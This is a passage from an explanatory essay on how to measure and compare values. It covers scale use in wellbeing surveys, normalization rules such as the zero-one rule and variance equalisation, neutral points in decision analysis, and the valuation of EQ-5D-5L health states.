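where a is the shifter and b the stretcher. Suppose, for illustration, that Ira and Jill rate the darkness of three grey squares. Ira answers 2, 5 and 8, and Jill answers 4, 5 and 6. Her answers are a third as far apart as his, so her b is a third of his. If she treats questions about her life in the same way, a rise in her life satisfaction from 5 to 6 reports as large an improvement as a rise from 5 to 8 in his. The shifter cancels out when a researcher compares Jill's answers before and after some event. The stretcher does not, so even a study of changes can go wrong.

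Among about 3,350 workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use. Some differences persisted across a person's answers to different questions, and others were specific to one dimension of wellbeing. The differences also correlated with demographics, so they don't cancel out in the averages of large groups as purely random differences largely would, and a researcher could mistake them for differences in wellbeing.

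Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati reviewed the working paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. Both praised the method highly, but Kaiser wanted more diverse and more reliable samples. The method also assumes that Jill uses numbers the same way when rating her life as when rating grey squares. If she sees less contrast between the squares than Ira does, the method will treat a difference in eyesight as a difference in how she uses numbers. Even a perfect correction would only establish what her answers mean. She and Ira could use every number the same way and still differ greatly in how much value lies between their best and worst lives.

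Some respondents simplify the scale to a few focal values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people are more likely to do this and, to a lesser extent, so are people with lower incomes. The effect is large enough to help explain why education seems to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers adjust for income. It has also led researchers to underestimate how much income contributes to life satisfaction. Shifting and stretching the scale can't correct this, because someone who rounds 8 up to 10 gives the same answer as someone who meant 10.

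### What a floor or a ceiling hides

The ends of the scale cause a similar loss even when everyone answers carefully. Suppose a pain clinic's wellbeing scale runs from 0, for a value of −2, to 10, for a value of 8, with one point per unit of value. Patients at −2 and −20 both have to answer 0. One treatment would raise the first patient from −2 to −1, and the clinic would record a gain of one point. Another would raise the second patient from −20 to −6, but the clinic would record no gain because she would still be below the bottom of the scale. If the clinic funds the treatment that adds more points, it will choose a gain of 1 unit of value over a gain of 14.

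A ceiling hides differences at the top of a scale, as a floor does at the bottom. Two excellent options both get 10 however far apart they are, and an improvement from 9 to something far beyond 10 adds only one point. An analyst who knows how a scale was stretched can reverse the stretch, because different values still have different scores. But no formula can recover differences between values that a floor or ceiling has given the same score. The only remedy is to collect more information, for example by asking everyone who answered 0 a further question.

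The wording of the ends determines how serious the problem is. If a survey describes 0 as "constant severe pain", the description is the same for everyone, but some people may be in a worse state, which the scale would hide. If it describes 0 as "the worst life you could have", nobody can be below it, but Jill's worst life may be much worse than Ira's.

### The zero-one rule

The zero-one rule takes the second course. It gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, and places everything else in proportion:

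u′(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

The evaluator then adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The rule needs five premises:

1. Each person has a utility function on an interval scale. Preferences among gambles can supply one. If Ira is indifferent between y and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of his best option and a 70 percent chance of his worst, then y is worth 0.3 to him.
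2. The function has a top and a bottom. If Jill could always imagine something better, there would be nothing to call 1.
3. The evaluator knows which options count when looking for the best and the worst. They might be the ones on the shortlist or everything a person can conceive of.
4. The distance from worst to best counts the same for everyone.
5. Gains to one person can offset equal losses to another.

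The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which people defend on different grounds. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) derives the rule from axioms. It starts from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method can turn people's separate rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that whether society ranks x above y depend only on how people rank x against y. Dhillon and Mertens work with preferences among gambles and weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by dropping the requirement that the collective ranking ignore how intense people's preferences are. The only method that satisfies the resulting axioms is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them.

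Dhillon and Mertens open their article with a quotation that explains why independence has to be relaxed. An evaluator can tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x only by seeing how both of them compare x and y with other alternatives, because every preference looks equally strong when x and y are the only options.

Other economists have reached the same rule from different axioms. Karni and Weymark add a requirement of impartiality for cases in which two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. All these proofs use only people's preferences, so the rule would give the same answer even if Jill had ten times as much at stake as Ira. The proofs therefore can't show that people's ranges are equal, though they give reasons to treat them as equal when the evaluator has only preferences to work with.

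### An option that breaks a tie

Dividing each person's values by the range of those values can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. If Ira values x at 1 and y at 0, while Jill values x at 0 and y at 1, the options tie. Then someone adds w, which is worth 0.5 to Ira and −9 to Jill. Jill's values now span 10 units, so the rule divides them by 10, and x beats y even though neither person has changed how they value x or y.

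| | Ira | Jill | Total | Ira, rescaled | Jill, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| w | 0.5 | −9 | −8.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Option w comes last either way and nobody chooses it, but x now beats y by 1.9 to 1. This reversal looks like the one in the government's manufacturing example, but the analyst there could correct the weights because the group had judged the swings.

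Whether the result is a mistake depends on what the original numbers meant. If Ira's and Jill's values were already in a common unit, x and y are equally good, and the rule introduced an error by shrinking the differences between Jill's values. If the units were arbitrary, the original tie was meaningless, and option w provides the first evidence of how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Choosing between x and y matters little to Jill compared with avoiding w, while for Ira it is the largest difference among the options.

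Jill has a reason to lie about how bad w is for her. If she claims that it is no worse than x, her values run from 0 to 1 again and the tie returns. A scale with a floor at 0 would have the same effect without her lying, because it would record w as 0. It would also hide how bad w is. If w were worth 1 to Ira, it would tie with x on such a scale, although their true totals would be −8 and 1.

### Is the rule true of preferences?

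Daniel Hausman defends the fourth premise differently, without appealing to fairness. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he asks what follows if a person's wellbeing consists only in the satisfaction of her preferences. His version of the rule applies to everything a person has conceived of, so adding w to a shortlist changes nothing if Jill had already thought of it.

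If people only rank outcomes, an evaluator can match the top of Ira's ranking with the top of Jill's, and the bottom with the bottom, but can't compare positions in between. Counting the outcomes above and below doesn't help, because how finely to divide outcomes is arbitrary, and gambles add infinitely many more. Unbounded utility functions don't help either, since everyone is then infinitely far from the top. An evaluator can compare positions in the middle only with bounded interval scales, and Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the one correct way to do it. If Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who insists that Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how much she suffers.

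Hausman does not recommend running a society by the zero-one rule. He concedes that under it, people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, since their actual lives fall further short of the top, and people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. He sees such results as a reason to reject the idea that wellbeing is preference satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that his arguments for the rule fail. She also argues that his requirement that a theory of wellbeing permit ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories.

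Hausman's argument from the ends of the ranking works best for comparing proportions. Two full glasses are equally full even if one holds twice as much water. Similarly, Ira and Jill could both have everything they want while one of them has gained far more by it. Hausman can answer that nothing in a preference ranking corresponds to the size of the glass, and if wellbeing is only preference satisfaction, he seems to be right. But an evaluator who adds up gains has to compare amounts as well as proportions. Barrett (2019) argues in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires* that defenders of satisfaction theories can meet the challenge by distinguishing preferences from desires.

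In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but accepted that the rule probably gives animals and humans equal weight.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) proposes another common unit, the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change that a person can perceive. If Jill can distinguish 40 steps between her worst and best options and Ira only 20, her range is twice as large as his. Unlike the zero-one rule, this proposal lets ranges differ and draws on something researchers can measure. But it gives more weight to people with finer perception, and a wine taster who notices more differences doesn't necessarily care more about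 each of them.

### Equalising the variance

Fairness alone does not require equalising the ranges. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that it would be just as symmetrical to give everyone's worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose choosing among such methods by a principle they call equal say, which holds that each party should have the same influence on the decision. They argue that this requires equal variance, the average squared distance of a party's values from their mean. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the problem has the same form when the parties are people.

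They object that the zero-one rule uses only the two extremes. Suppose Ira considers five of ten options acceptable and the other five unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group. Jill has one dream, one nightmare and eight options halfway between. The rule gives Ira five 1s and five 0s, and gives Jill one 1, one 0 and eight scores of 0.5. In most choices between two options, Ira's values differ by a full point and Jill's by half a point or nothing. His standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 and hers is 0.22, so equalising the variance multiplies her values by about 2.2 relative to his.

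In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a utilitarian theory on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories are given equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

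They also offer two formal arguments. In one, a person's values for n options are the coordinates of a point. Someone who values all options equally has no influence on the total, and her point lies on the line where all coordinates are equal, so a point's distance from that line measures influence. For values of −4 and 1, the nearest point on the line is (−1.5, −1.5), and the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance.

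But the result depends on how one measures distance. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument yields the zero-one rule. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument yields a rule that equalises the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but admit that this choice isn't obviously correct.

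Their other argument comes from voting theory. If a person is given slightly more weight, the chance that this flips a decision between two options is proportional to the difference in how much she values them. Her gain from a flip is that same difference, so her expected benefit is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference between pairs of options is twice the variance, so all parties benefit equally from a little extra weight only if their utilities have the same variance. Someone who cares only about the chance of being decisive would equalise the average absolute difference instead.

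Scaling each person's utilities to equal variance doesn't remove the dependence on other options. Adding w to x and y raises Jill's standard deviation to 11 times Ira's, so her preference for y over x counts one eleventh as much as his preference for x over y, compared with one tenth under the zero-one rule.

Adding duplicate options also changes the variance. Suppose Ira values x, y and z at 1, 0 and 0.5, and Jill values them at 0, 1 and 0. Under the zero-one rule, x and y tie. If their scales are adjusted to have equal variances, x wins, because Ira prefers it by 2.45 standard deviations and Jill prefers y by 2.12. If we then add three more versions of x that differ only in details nobody cares about, Ira's preference becomes 2.62 standard deviations and Jill's 2.68, so y wins. To prevent this, someone has to decide how much each option should count in the variance.

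Rescaling anew for each decision can make a group's choices cyclic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this for every method of this kind, and their example also works with 100 people. Forty of them rank C above B above A, thirty rank A above C above B, and thirty rank B above A above C. When only two options are available, rescaling makes everyone's preference equally strong, so the majority wins. B therefore beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

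They therefore prefer to calculate the variance across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how probable each decision was before any evidence came in. This removes the circularity and allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. Hardly anyone could do the calculation, but they reply that they are describing what makes a decision right, which need not be a procedure that anyone can follow. People also disagree about probabilities, so an evaluator comparing several people has to impose one set of probabilities on all of them.

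A more basic objection is that equal say can be the wrong aim. Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues consider the worry that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. The case for equal say is stronger for people, because they can be treated unfairly. Equal say would also stop someone with enormously strong preferences from dictating every decision. But it would scale down the preferences of a person whose stakes are high because she is seriously ill. The three disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how values really compare.

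*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by someone who worked on the problem, says that the search for a principled method of comparing utilities "failed" in a certain sense, because no candidate was clearly the best. It also notes that a method that respects unanimous preferences and gives no single person all the power can neither ignore irrelevant alternatives nor be immune to lying. A group that rescales its members' ratings should therefore settle the list of options before anyone rates them, so that nobody can change the winner by adding an option.

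## What the neutral point is and how it can be found

A group that has settled its options and weights can rank the options, but it also needs the neutral point to tell whether the top-ranked option is worth having. The tenant with the two flats took her current flat as neutral, but people use the word in at least four other ways.

### Five meanings of neutral

Suppose the tenant also scores each flat's garden from 0 to 10. A garden scoring 3 would be worth as much to her as no garden, because the pleasure of sitting in it would just make up for the weeding. Her present garden scores 6. The photographs in the advertisement led her to expect an 8. She would refuse any flat whose garden scores below 1, because a garden that bad would have rats.

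| What "neutral" refers to | Question that finds it | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | Which garden would be no better and no worse than none? | 3 |
| Status quo | How good is the garden she has now? | 6 |
| Expectation | How good a garden did she expect? | 8 |
| Least acceptable level | Below which score would she refuse the flat, whatever else it offered? | 1 |
| Middle of the printed scale | Which mark is halfway between the ends? | 5 |

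If the garden turns out to score 5, it is better than no garden, worse than the one she has, disappointing, and acceptable. These judgments don't conflict, because each compares the garden with something different.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. If she is deciding whether to move, she should count from 6. If her new landlord offers to pave the garden over, she should count from 3, the score for having no garden. The 8 helps predict her mood at the viewing, but an exaggerated advertisement doesn't make the garden any worse to live with. She can use the limit of 1 to rule out gardens. A garden that scores 2 is above that limit but worse than none, and she might still accept it in exchange for a quiet bedroom. The 5 is only the printed midpoint of the scale.

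Not all five meanings apply to every criterion. Every flat has some noise level, so the tenant can't use the absence of one as her neutral point. She also has to use the same meaning on every criterion. If she measured quietness from her current flat but the garden from having none, her current flat would get three points for its garden, even though comparing it with itself should give zero.

### Why the bottom and the middle are not neutral by construction

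The lowest point on a scale represents the worst level the scale allows or, on a local scale, the worst of the options being compared. It is neutral only when nothing on the scale is bad. The number of spare parking spaces might be such a scale for someone who doesn't mind having none.

On an evenly spaced scale, the middle is neutral only if the best mark is exactly as good as the worst mark is bad. The tenant's quietness scale, with its neutral point at 8, didn't meet this condition.

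A scale can have a neutral point without being symmetrical around it. In *Bipolar and bivariate models in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot (2008) define a level as neutral if the decision maker considers everything she prefers to it good and everything she likes less than it bad. A car buyer might consider a top speed of 150 km/h neutral. An analyst can then pair each level above neutral with one below it. If the lower level in each pair is exactly as bad as the upper one is good, the analyst has to ask about only half of the scale. But many people's values fall faster below neutral than they rise above it, so the analyst has to ask them about both halves.

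Whether a criterion has a neutral point depends on what it compares. Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot observe that "more attractive than" has one, at the border between attraction and repulsion, but no upper limit, since one can always find something more attractive. Anyone who sets up a scale of attractiveness from 0 to 10 therefore has to choose where it stops. "More permitted than" has an upper limit, "completely permitted", but no neutral point in their sense.

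Labreuche and Grabisch's unipolar scale starts at "completely unacceptable" and doesn't mark the neutral point, so an option with a value of 0.4 could be attractive or repulsive. On a bipolar scale with neutral at 0, the sign of the value shows which it is.

### Two reference levels on each criterion

To put several criteria on bipolar scales that share a unit, an analyst needs a second reference level besides neutral. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick use a level they call "good", which the decision maker would find completely satisfying even if something better exists. Their construction has four steps:

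1. The decision maker names a neutral level and a good level on each criterion.
2. Taking one criterion at a time, she imagines options that are neutral on all the others, and judges how large the differences between them are relative to one another. This gives an interval scale for that criterion.
3. The analyst assigns 0 to the neutral level and 1 to the good level on every criterion.
4. She judges, in the same way, imaginary options that are good on some criteria and neutral on the rest. The analyst gives 0 to the option that is neutral on everything and 1 to the option that is good on everything.

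Setting neutral to 0 turns each interval scale into a ratio scale. If "good" also has the same number on every scale, the analyst can change the unit only by multiplying all the scales by the same positive number. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick call these commensurable ratio scales. When "good" is set to 1, a better level gets a value above 1.

Step 4 shows what the criteria are worth, alone and in combination. Suppose two criteria are equally important. If being good on only one is worth almost nothing, the criteria complement each other, because the decision maker needs both. If it is worth almost 1, either can substitute for the other. If it is worth 0.5, their contributions add up, and a weighted sum with weights of 0.5 fits. An analyst who assumes a weighted sum from the start needs judgments only of the options that are good on a single criterion. Without that assumption, n criteria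 require judgments of 2ⁿ options, or 1,024 for ten criteria.

The tenant's neutral levels are 8 for quietness and 5 for the kitchen. Suppose she considers 9 a good score for quietness and 7.5 a good score for the kitchen. Going from neutral to good is then worth 1 for quietness and 0.5 for the kitchen, so the weights in the weighted sum are 2/3 and 1/3. Flat A gets 1 for quietness and −1.2 for its kitchen, which gives a weighted total of 0.27. Flat B gets −3 and 1.6, for a total of −1.47. These totals are her original values of +0.4 and −2.2 divided by 1.5, so they keep their signs, which show that A is an improvement on her current flat and B isn't.

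These weights are swing weights, with neutral and good as the ends of the swing, so a mistake about "good" does little harm in a weighted sum. If the tenant had called 10 good for quietness, the swing would have been worth twice as much to her and the weights would have become 0.8 and 0.2. Flat A would have scored 0.16 and flat B −0.88, which still have the right signs. A mistake about neutral is more serious. If she had taken the middle of the scale as neutral for quietness, flat B would have been worth 0 for quietness and +0.8 for its kitchen. Its total would have been positive, and she might have chosen it.

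The construction assumes that the decision maker can recognise the neutral and good levels on every criterion, and that "good" means the same degree of satisfaction on each. She must also be able to say how many times larger one difference is than another, and her answers must be consistent. For example, if one difference is twice another, which is three times a third, then the first must be six times the third. An option that is good on one criterion and neutral on the others must be better than one that is neutral on all of them, and making another criterion good must never make an option worse. Steps 2 and 4 use only options with neutral or good levels on the other criteria, so the construction doesn't assume from the outset that criteria are independent.

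The assumption that "good" is equally good on every criterion is the hardest to check. It matters in rules that compare scores on different criteria directly, such as judging an option by its worst score, but hardly matters in a weighted sum, because the weights account for any difference in value between a good kitchen and good quietness.

### How MACBETH asks the questions

Few people can say that one improvement is 2.7 times as large as another, so the MACBETH method, which Vansnick developed with Carlos Bana e Costa, uses verbal judgements instead. The decision maker compares two levels at a time and classifies the difference in attractiveness as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme, or says there is none. The analyst then looks for a score for each level, such that pairs in a stronger category have a larger difference in score.

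Suppose the tenant calls the improvement in quietness from 8 to 9 weak and the improvement from 5 to 8 strong. If she also called the improvement from 5 to 9 moderate, the analyst would ask her to reconsider, because that range includes the strong improvement from 5 to 8. If 8 is neutral, with a value of 0, and 9 is good, with a value of 1, her answers imply only that the value of 5 is below −1. To arrive at −3, the analyst has to propose a number and ask whether the drop from 8 to 5 matters three times as much as the gain from 8 to 9. The categories make the first answers easier, but she still has to make the finer judgment herself.

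With reference levels, she also avoids some strange questions. Labreuche and Grabisch point out that most people can't say whether they prefer a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h. MACBETH builds the scale for each criterion separately, so she has to compare only the reference levels across criteria. To set the weights, she compares an option at the lower reference level on every criterion with options that reach the upper level on one criterion. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick consider it an advantage that these options are imaginary, because nobody is emotionally attached to them.

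MACBETH needs two reference levels, but the lower one doesn't have to be neutral. Labreuche and Grabisch describe the method with an unacceptable level at the bottom. The weights are equally valid then, but a positive total no longer means an option is attractive.

Some decisions require more than two reference levels, and calling just one of them neutral would obscure the others. *Using multiple reference levels in Multi-Criteria Decision Aid* (Labreuche and Grabisch, 2018) gives the example of engineers who specify what a system must have, what it should have and what would be nice to have. A design that falls short of "must have" on any attribute is unacceptable. Between "must have" and "should have", the engineers judge a design by its weaker attribute. They let one attribute fully compensate for another only between "should have" and "nice to have".

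### A scale with death at zero

Health economics has a bipolar scale whose neutral point affects which treatments a health service pays for. Full health is 1 and being dead is 0, so any state that people consider worse than being dead has a negative value. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, describes these anchors as a convention. Economists multiply the value of each state by the time a patient spends in it to calculate quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, so a year in full health is one QALY.

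This zero is neutral in the presence-or-absence sense, because living a year in a state worth 0 is no better or worse than not living that year.

Researchers often describe the states with the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients rate each of these on five levels, which produces a five-digit profile, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026). There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles, and a value set assigns a number to each.

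The numbers come from interviews in which people trade length of life for quality. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, set out the procedure for a new British value set. The interviewer describes a health state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in that state. If the answer is x, the state has the value

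v = x / 10

Someone who thinks 7 healthy years are as good as 10 years with severe pain values that pain at 0.7. For a state worse than being dead this question has no answer, because even x = 0 would be too good. The interviewer therefore adds 10 years in full health before the 10 years in the bad state, and asks how many healthy years would be as good as all 20. The equation is then 10 + 10v = x, so

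v = (x − 10) / 10

If a person judges 6 healthy years to be as good as 10 healthy years followed by 10 in the bad state, they would give up 4 healthy years to avoid the bad state, and its value is −0.4. The lowest possible answer, x = 0, gives −1. Someone who finds the state even worse cannot say so, so the analysis uses a Tobit model, a regression that can treat a recorded −1 as "−1 or lower".

Time trade-off assumes that a healthy year counts the same whenever it comes. People who care less about distant years will give them up more easily, so a state they regard as half as good as full health gets a value below 0.5. This doesn't change where zero falls, because a person who is indifferent between living in a state and being dead will answer 0 to the ordinary question and 10 to the one with extra years, however much she cares about distant years. The method is therefore better at finding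 the neutral point than at measuring distances from it, provided people understand the task.

Rowen and her co-authors carried out the study in 2023 and published it as *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). They interviewed 1,200 adults, 1,102 of them by video. Each person valued 10 of the study's 102 states, and the model supplied values for the rest. According to ISPOR's summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, the worst state has a value of −0.567. Ten years in that state would count as −5.67 QALYs.

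*Valuing health-related quality of life*, which reports an earlier value set for England based on interviews with 996 people, put the same state at −0.285, half as far below dead. In that value set, 5.1 percent of states were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the value set for an older version of the questionnaire. Rowen and colleagues recount that reviewers criticised the English data because many answers fell on easily reached values such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and because participants made little use of the task for states worse than dead. The value set's developers disputed some of the criticisms. In the new study, everyone practised both versions of the task before starting, and could flag answers they wanted to reconsider after seeing the ranking their answers implied.

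The difference affects the range as well as the neutral point. Moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.567 QALYs on the new values and 1.285 on the earlier English ones. Preferences can also change. NICE, which evaluates treatments for the health service in England, argued in a consultation on the new value set that what matters to people about their health has probably changed since the 1990s, when researchers collected the data for the older questionnaire.

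### Where people put neutral on a life-satisfaction scale

Time trade-off fixes death at 0 and has people place health states relative to it. In life satisfaction surveys, the scale from 0 to 10 is already set, and researchers have to find which point on it is neutral.

In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues directly asked 128 people in the UK, recruited through an online panel, where on the scale they would be if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. The mean answer was 5.3, and 69.5 percent chose exactly 5. They also asked 79 of these people at what level their lives would cease to be worth living for them, disregarding any effects on others. The mean answer was 1.26, with almost half answering 0 and another fifth answering 1.

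By these averages, someone who rates her life at 3 is dissatisfied on balance but still has a life worth living. A year lived at 6 is worth 0.7 points if researchers set the neutral point at 5.3, and about 4.7 points if they set it at 1.26.

In other small surveys, respondents also placed the point where life stops being worth living far below the middle of the scale. Samuelsson and colleagues cite an unpublished UK survey in which 75 people said, on average, that they would prefer not to exist if their satisfaction were about 2 out of 10. A survey of 70 people by the research organisation IDinsight gave 0.56. In a pilot by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 35 people gave a mean of 24.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the scale mixed pain, suffering and happiness.

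These averages could be too high. Someone whose life would still be worth living at 0 has a neutral point below the lowest number on the scale. She can choose "other", which the researchers left out of the average, or answer 0, which is higher than her neutral point.

The estimates may also be too low. Respondents may have felt it was wrong to call any life not worth living unless it is truly miserable. They may have imagined being at that level for a while rather than permanently, or counted the effects on their families despite the instructions. Samuelsson and colleagues consider the questions demanding and don't regard 1.3 as an established estimate of the neutral point.

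The gap between 5.3 and 1.3 doesn't have to be a mistake, though. A person can be dissatisfied with how her life has gone and still enjoy most of her days. If she thinks happiness is what makes her life good, she has no reason to consider it bad just because she rates it at 3. On that view, life satisfaction is a poor measure of her wellbeing, and its zero needn't coincide with the point at which she would be better off dead. If satisfaction is all that matters, one might expect the two points to coincide, unless people are free to decide for themselves what level of satisfaction makes life worth living. More interviews alone can't settle this, because the answer depends partly on which theory of wellbeing is right.

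Even the popular answer of 5 needs some caution. When Samuelsson and colleagues asked about the ends of the scale, 47.7 percent took 0 to mean the least satisfied that any human could be, but only 34.4 percent took 10 to mean the most satisfied that any human could be. Only 70 percent gave both ends the same scope. If a respondent's 0 is the worst life any human could have and her 10 is the best she could hope for herself, 0 is probably much further from neutral than 10 is. She can still put neutral at 5, but then each point below 5 must cover more value than each point above it. She may also have chosen 5 only because it looked like the expected answer.

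### When good and bad do not cancel

All of these methods assume that a person's view of something fits on a single line. Some psychologists object that people's good and bad feelings are separate. Someone may feel pleasure at the thought of eating a bar of chocolate and guilt at her greed, and the two don't merge into a mild feeling. On a single line, strong pleasure and equally strong guilt would put the chocolate at 0, the same place as a glass of water she doesn't care about.

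The psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed a bivariate model, with one unipolar scale for the good and another for the bad. On these scales, the water is at (0, 0) and the chocolate perhaps at (8, 8). The distinction is useful in practice because a manufacturer could make the chocolate much more attractive by removing the guilt, but could do nothing similar for the water.

*Bivariate Grid Scale Based Multiple Attribute Evaluation Technique (GAMETE) with Incomplete Information* (Souissi, Zavadskas and Chakhar, 2025) builds a decision method on this model and illustrates it with the choice of a site for a logistics centre. Evaluators place each option on a grid according to how good and how bad it is on an intangible criterion. Existing methods that record acceptance and rejection as two numbers often limit how large both can be. In one popular family of methods, the squares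 of the two numbers can't add up to more than 1. An evaluator therefore can't record 0.8 for acceptance and 0.7 for rejection, because the squares add up to 1.13.

But a shopper must eventually buy the chocolate or leave it. Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot describe how she maps both feelings onto a single bipolar line and acts according to which side of neutral she lands on. Souissi and colleagues also convert each position on the grid into one index before ranking the options. The neutral point is therefore still necessary despite the objection, but a neutral score can describe two very different states of mind, and an analyst who records only that score can't tell them apart.

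In psychological experiments, the bad usually counts for more than the good in this conversion. When both feelings are at their strongest, the result is negative. The life-satisfaction survey's question about being just as satisfied as dissatisfied covers both people who feel little of either and people who feel a lot of both. If dissatisfaction weighs more, a life with equal amounts of each is somewhat bad, and the neutral point should lie above 5.3. That would make the low answers about when life stops being worth living even harder to explain.

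Some apparent ambivalence disappears when the analyst describes the problem better. Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot argue that the chocolate involves two criteria, taste and effect on diet, each with its own neutral point. They suggest replacing the chocolate with steamed broccoli, which many people don't enjoy although everyone agrees that it is good for them. A car buyer may consider a top speed of 150 km/h good because it is well above an undesirable 120, and bad because it is well below a desirable 180. Splitting the criterion doesn't help here, because she is comparing the same speed with two reference levels, as the tenant did with a garden that was better than none but worse than the one she had. She can resolve the conflict by deciding which comparison matters for her choice.

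When feelings really are mixed, an analyst can either find the net result on each criterion and then aggregate across criteria, or aggregate the good and the bad separately and then subtract. Both methods give the same result for weighted sums that use the same weights for good and bad. Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's model of choice, uses the second method and allows different rules for aggregating the good and the bad. An analyst who applies different rules to scores from a single bad-to-good scale must locate neutral before ranking anything, because a score's contribution depends on which side of neutral it falls.

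## When the neutral point changes the ranking

An analyst who treats good and bad scores alike may still need the neutral point to rank her options, depending on the aggregation rule. Moving the zero of a scale adds the same constant to every score on it, so she can check whether adding a constant can change which option wins. If it can, she has to know where the zero belongs before she can trust the ranking.

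Moving the neutral point doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum over a fixed list of criteria, as with the tenant's two flats. If she adds a constant cᵢ to every option's score on criterion i, every total rises by the same amount, Σ wᵢcᵢ, even if the constants differ between criteria.

### Lists of different lengths

The constants cancel because every option has a score on every criterion, but they no longer cancel when one option has more parts than another. Suppose a festival offers one pass for three concerts that a visitor scores at 4 out of 10 each, and another for two concerts that she scores at 5 each. Adding the scores puts the longer programme ahead by 12 to 10. But if a concert scoring 3 is only as good as an evening at home, the neutral point is 3. Subtracting it from every score removes 9 points from the longer programme and 6 from the shorter one, which puts the shorter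 programme ahead by 4 to 3. For a neutral point n, the totals are 12 − 3n and 10 − 2n, so the programmes tie when n is 2 and the shorter one ranks higher when n is greater.

The visitor could also make the lists equally long by adding a free evening to the shorter programme. The position of the zero then no longer matters, but she has to score the free evening. If she gives it 3, the shorter programme wins 13 to 12. Adding up only the concert scores has the same effect as giving the free evening 0, the score for the worst possible concert.

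Ranking by average doesn't depend on where the zero is, but it doesn't account for quantity. A third concert scoring 4 would lower the shorter programme's average from 5 to 4.67, even though the visitor would enjoy it.

The same problem arises when someone compares lives of different lengths. Five years at a life satisfaction of 6 add up to 30 points, and four years at 7 add up to 28. If the neutral point is 1.26, the lower figure from the British survey described earlier, the five years are worth slightly more (23.7 against 23.0). If it is 5.3, the higher figure, the four years are worth almost twice as much (6.8 against 3.5).

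### Adding up experience over time

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, work out what it takes to add up experience. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment its instant utility, and ask how to get from there to the total utility of something that lasts, such as a medical procedure. They propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment better never lowers the total.
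3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when there is a value function v, never decreasing and with v(0) = 0 at neutral, such that the total ranks experiences in the same order as

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t. The person reporting her experience has to be able to say which of two moments is better and to recognise a neutral one. She doesn't have to say how much better one moment is than another. The resulting values form a ratio scale.

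The first axiom lets an analyst compare experiences of different lengths, as the free evening did for the concerts. To compare 60 seconds with 90, she adds 30 neutral seconds to the shorter experience, which she can do only if the scale has a neutral point.

Kahneman and colleagues compare neutral moments to feeling neither hot nor cold, and think people can recognise them. If someone keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neutral. The temperature that feels neutral varies, but they hold that the neutral feeling itself is constant. They therefore use it with some confidence to match a person's experiences at different times, and even to support comparisons between people.

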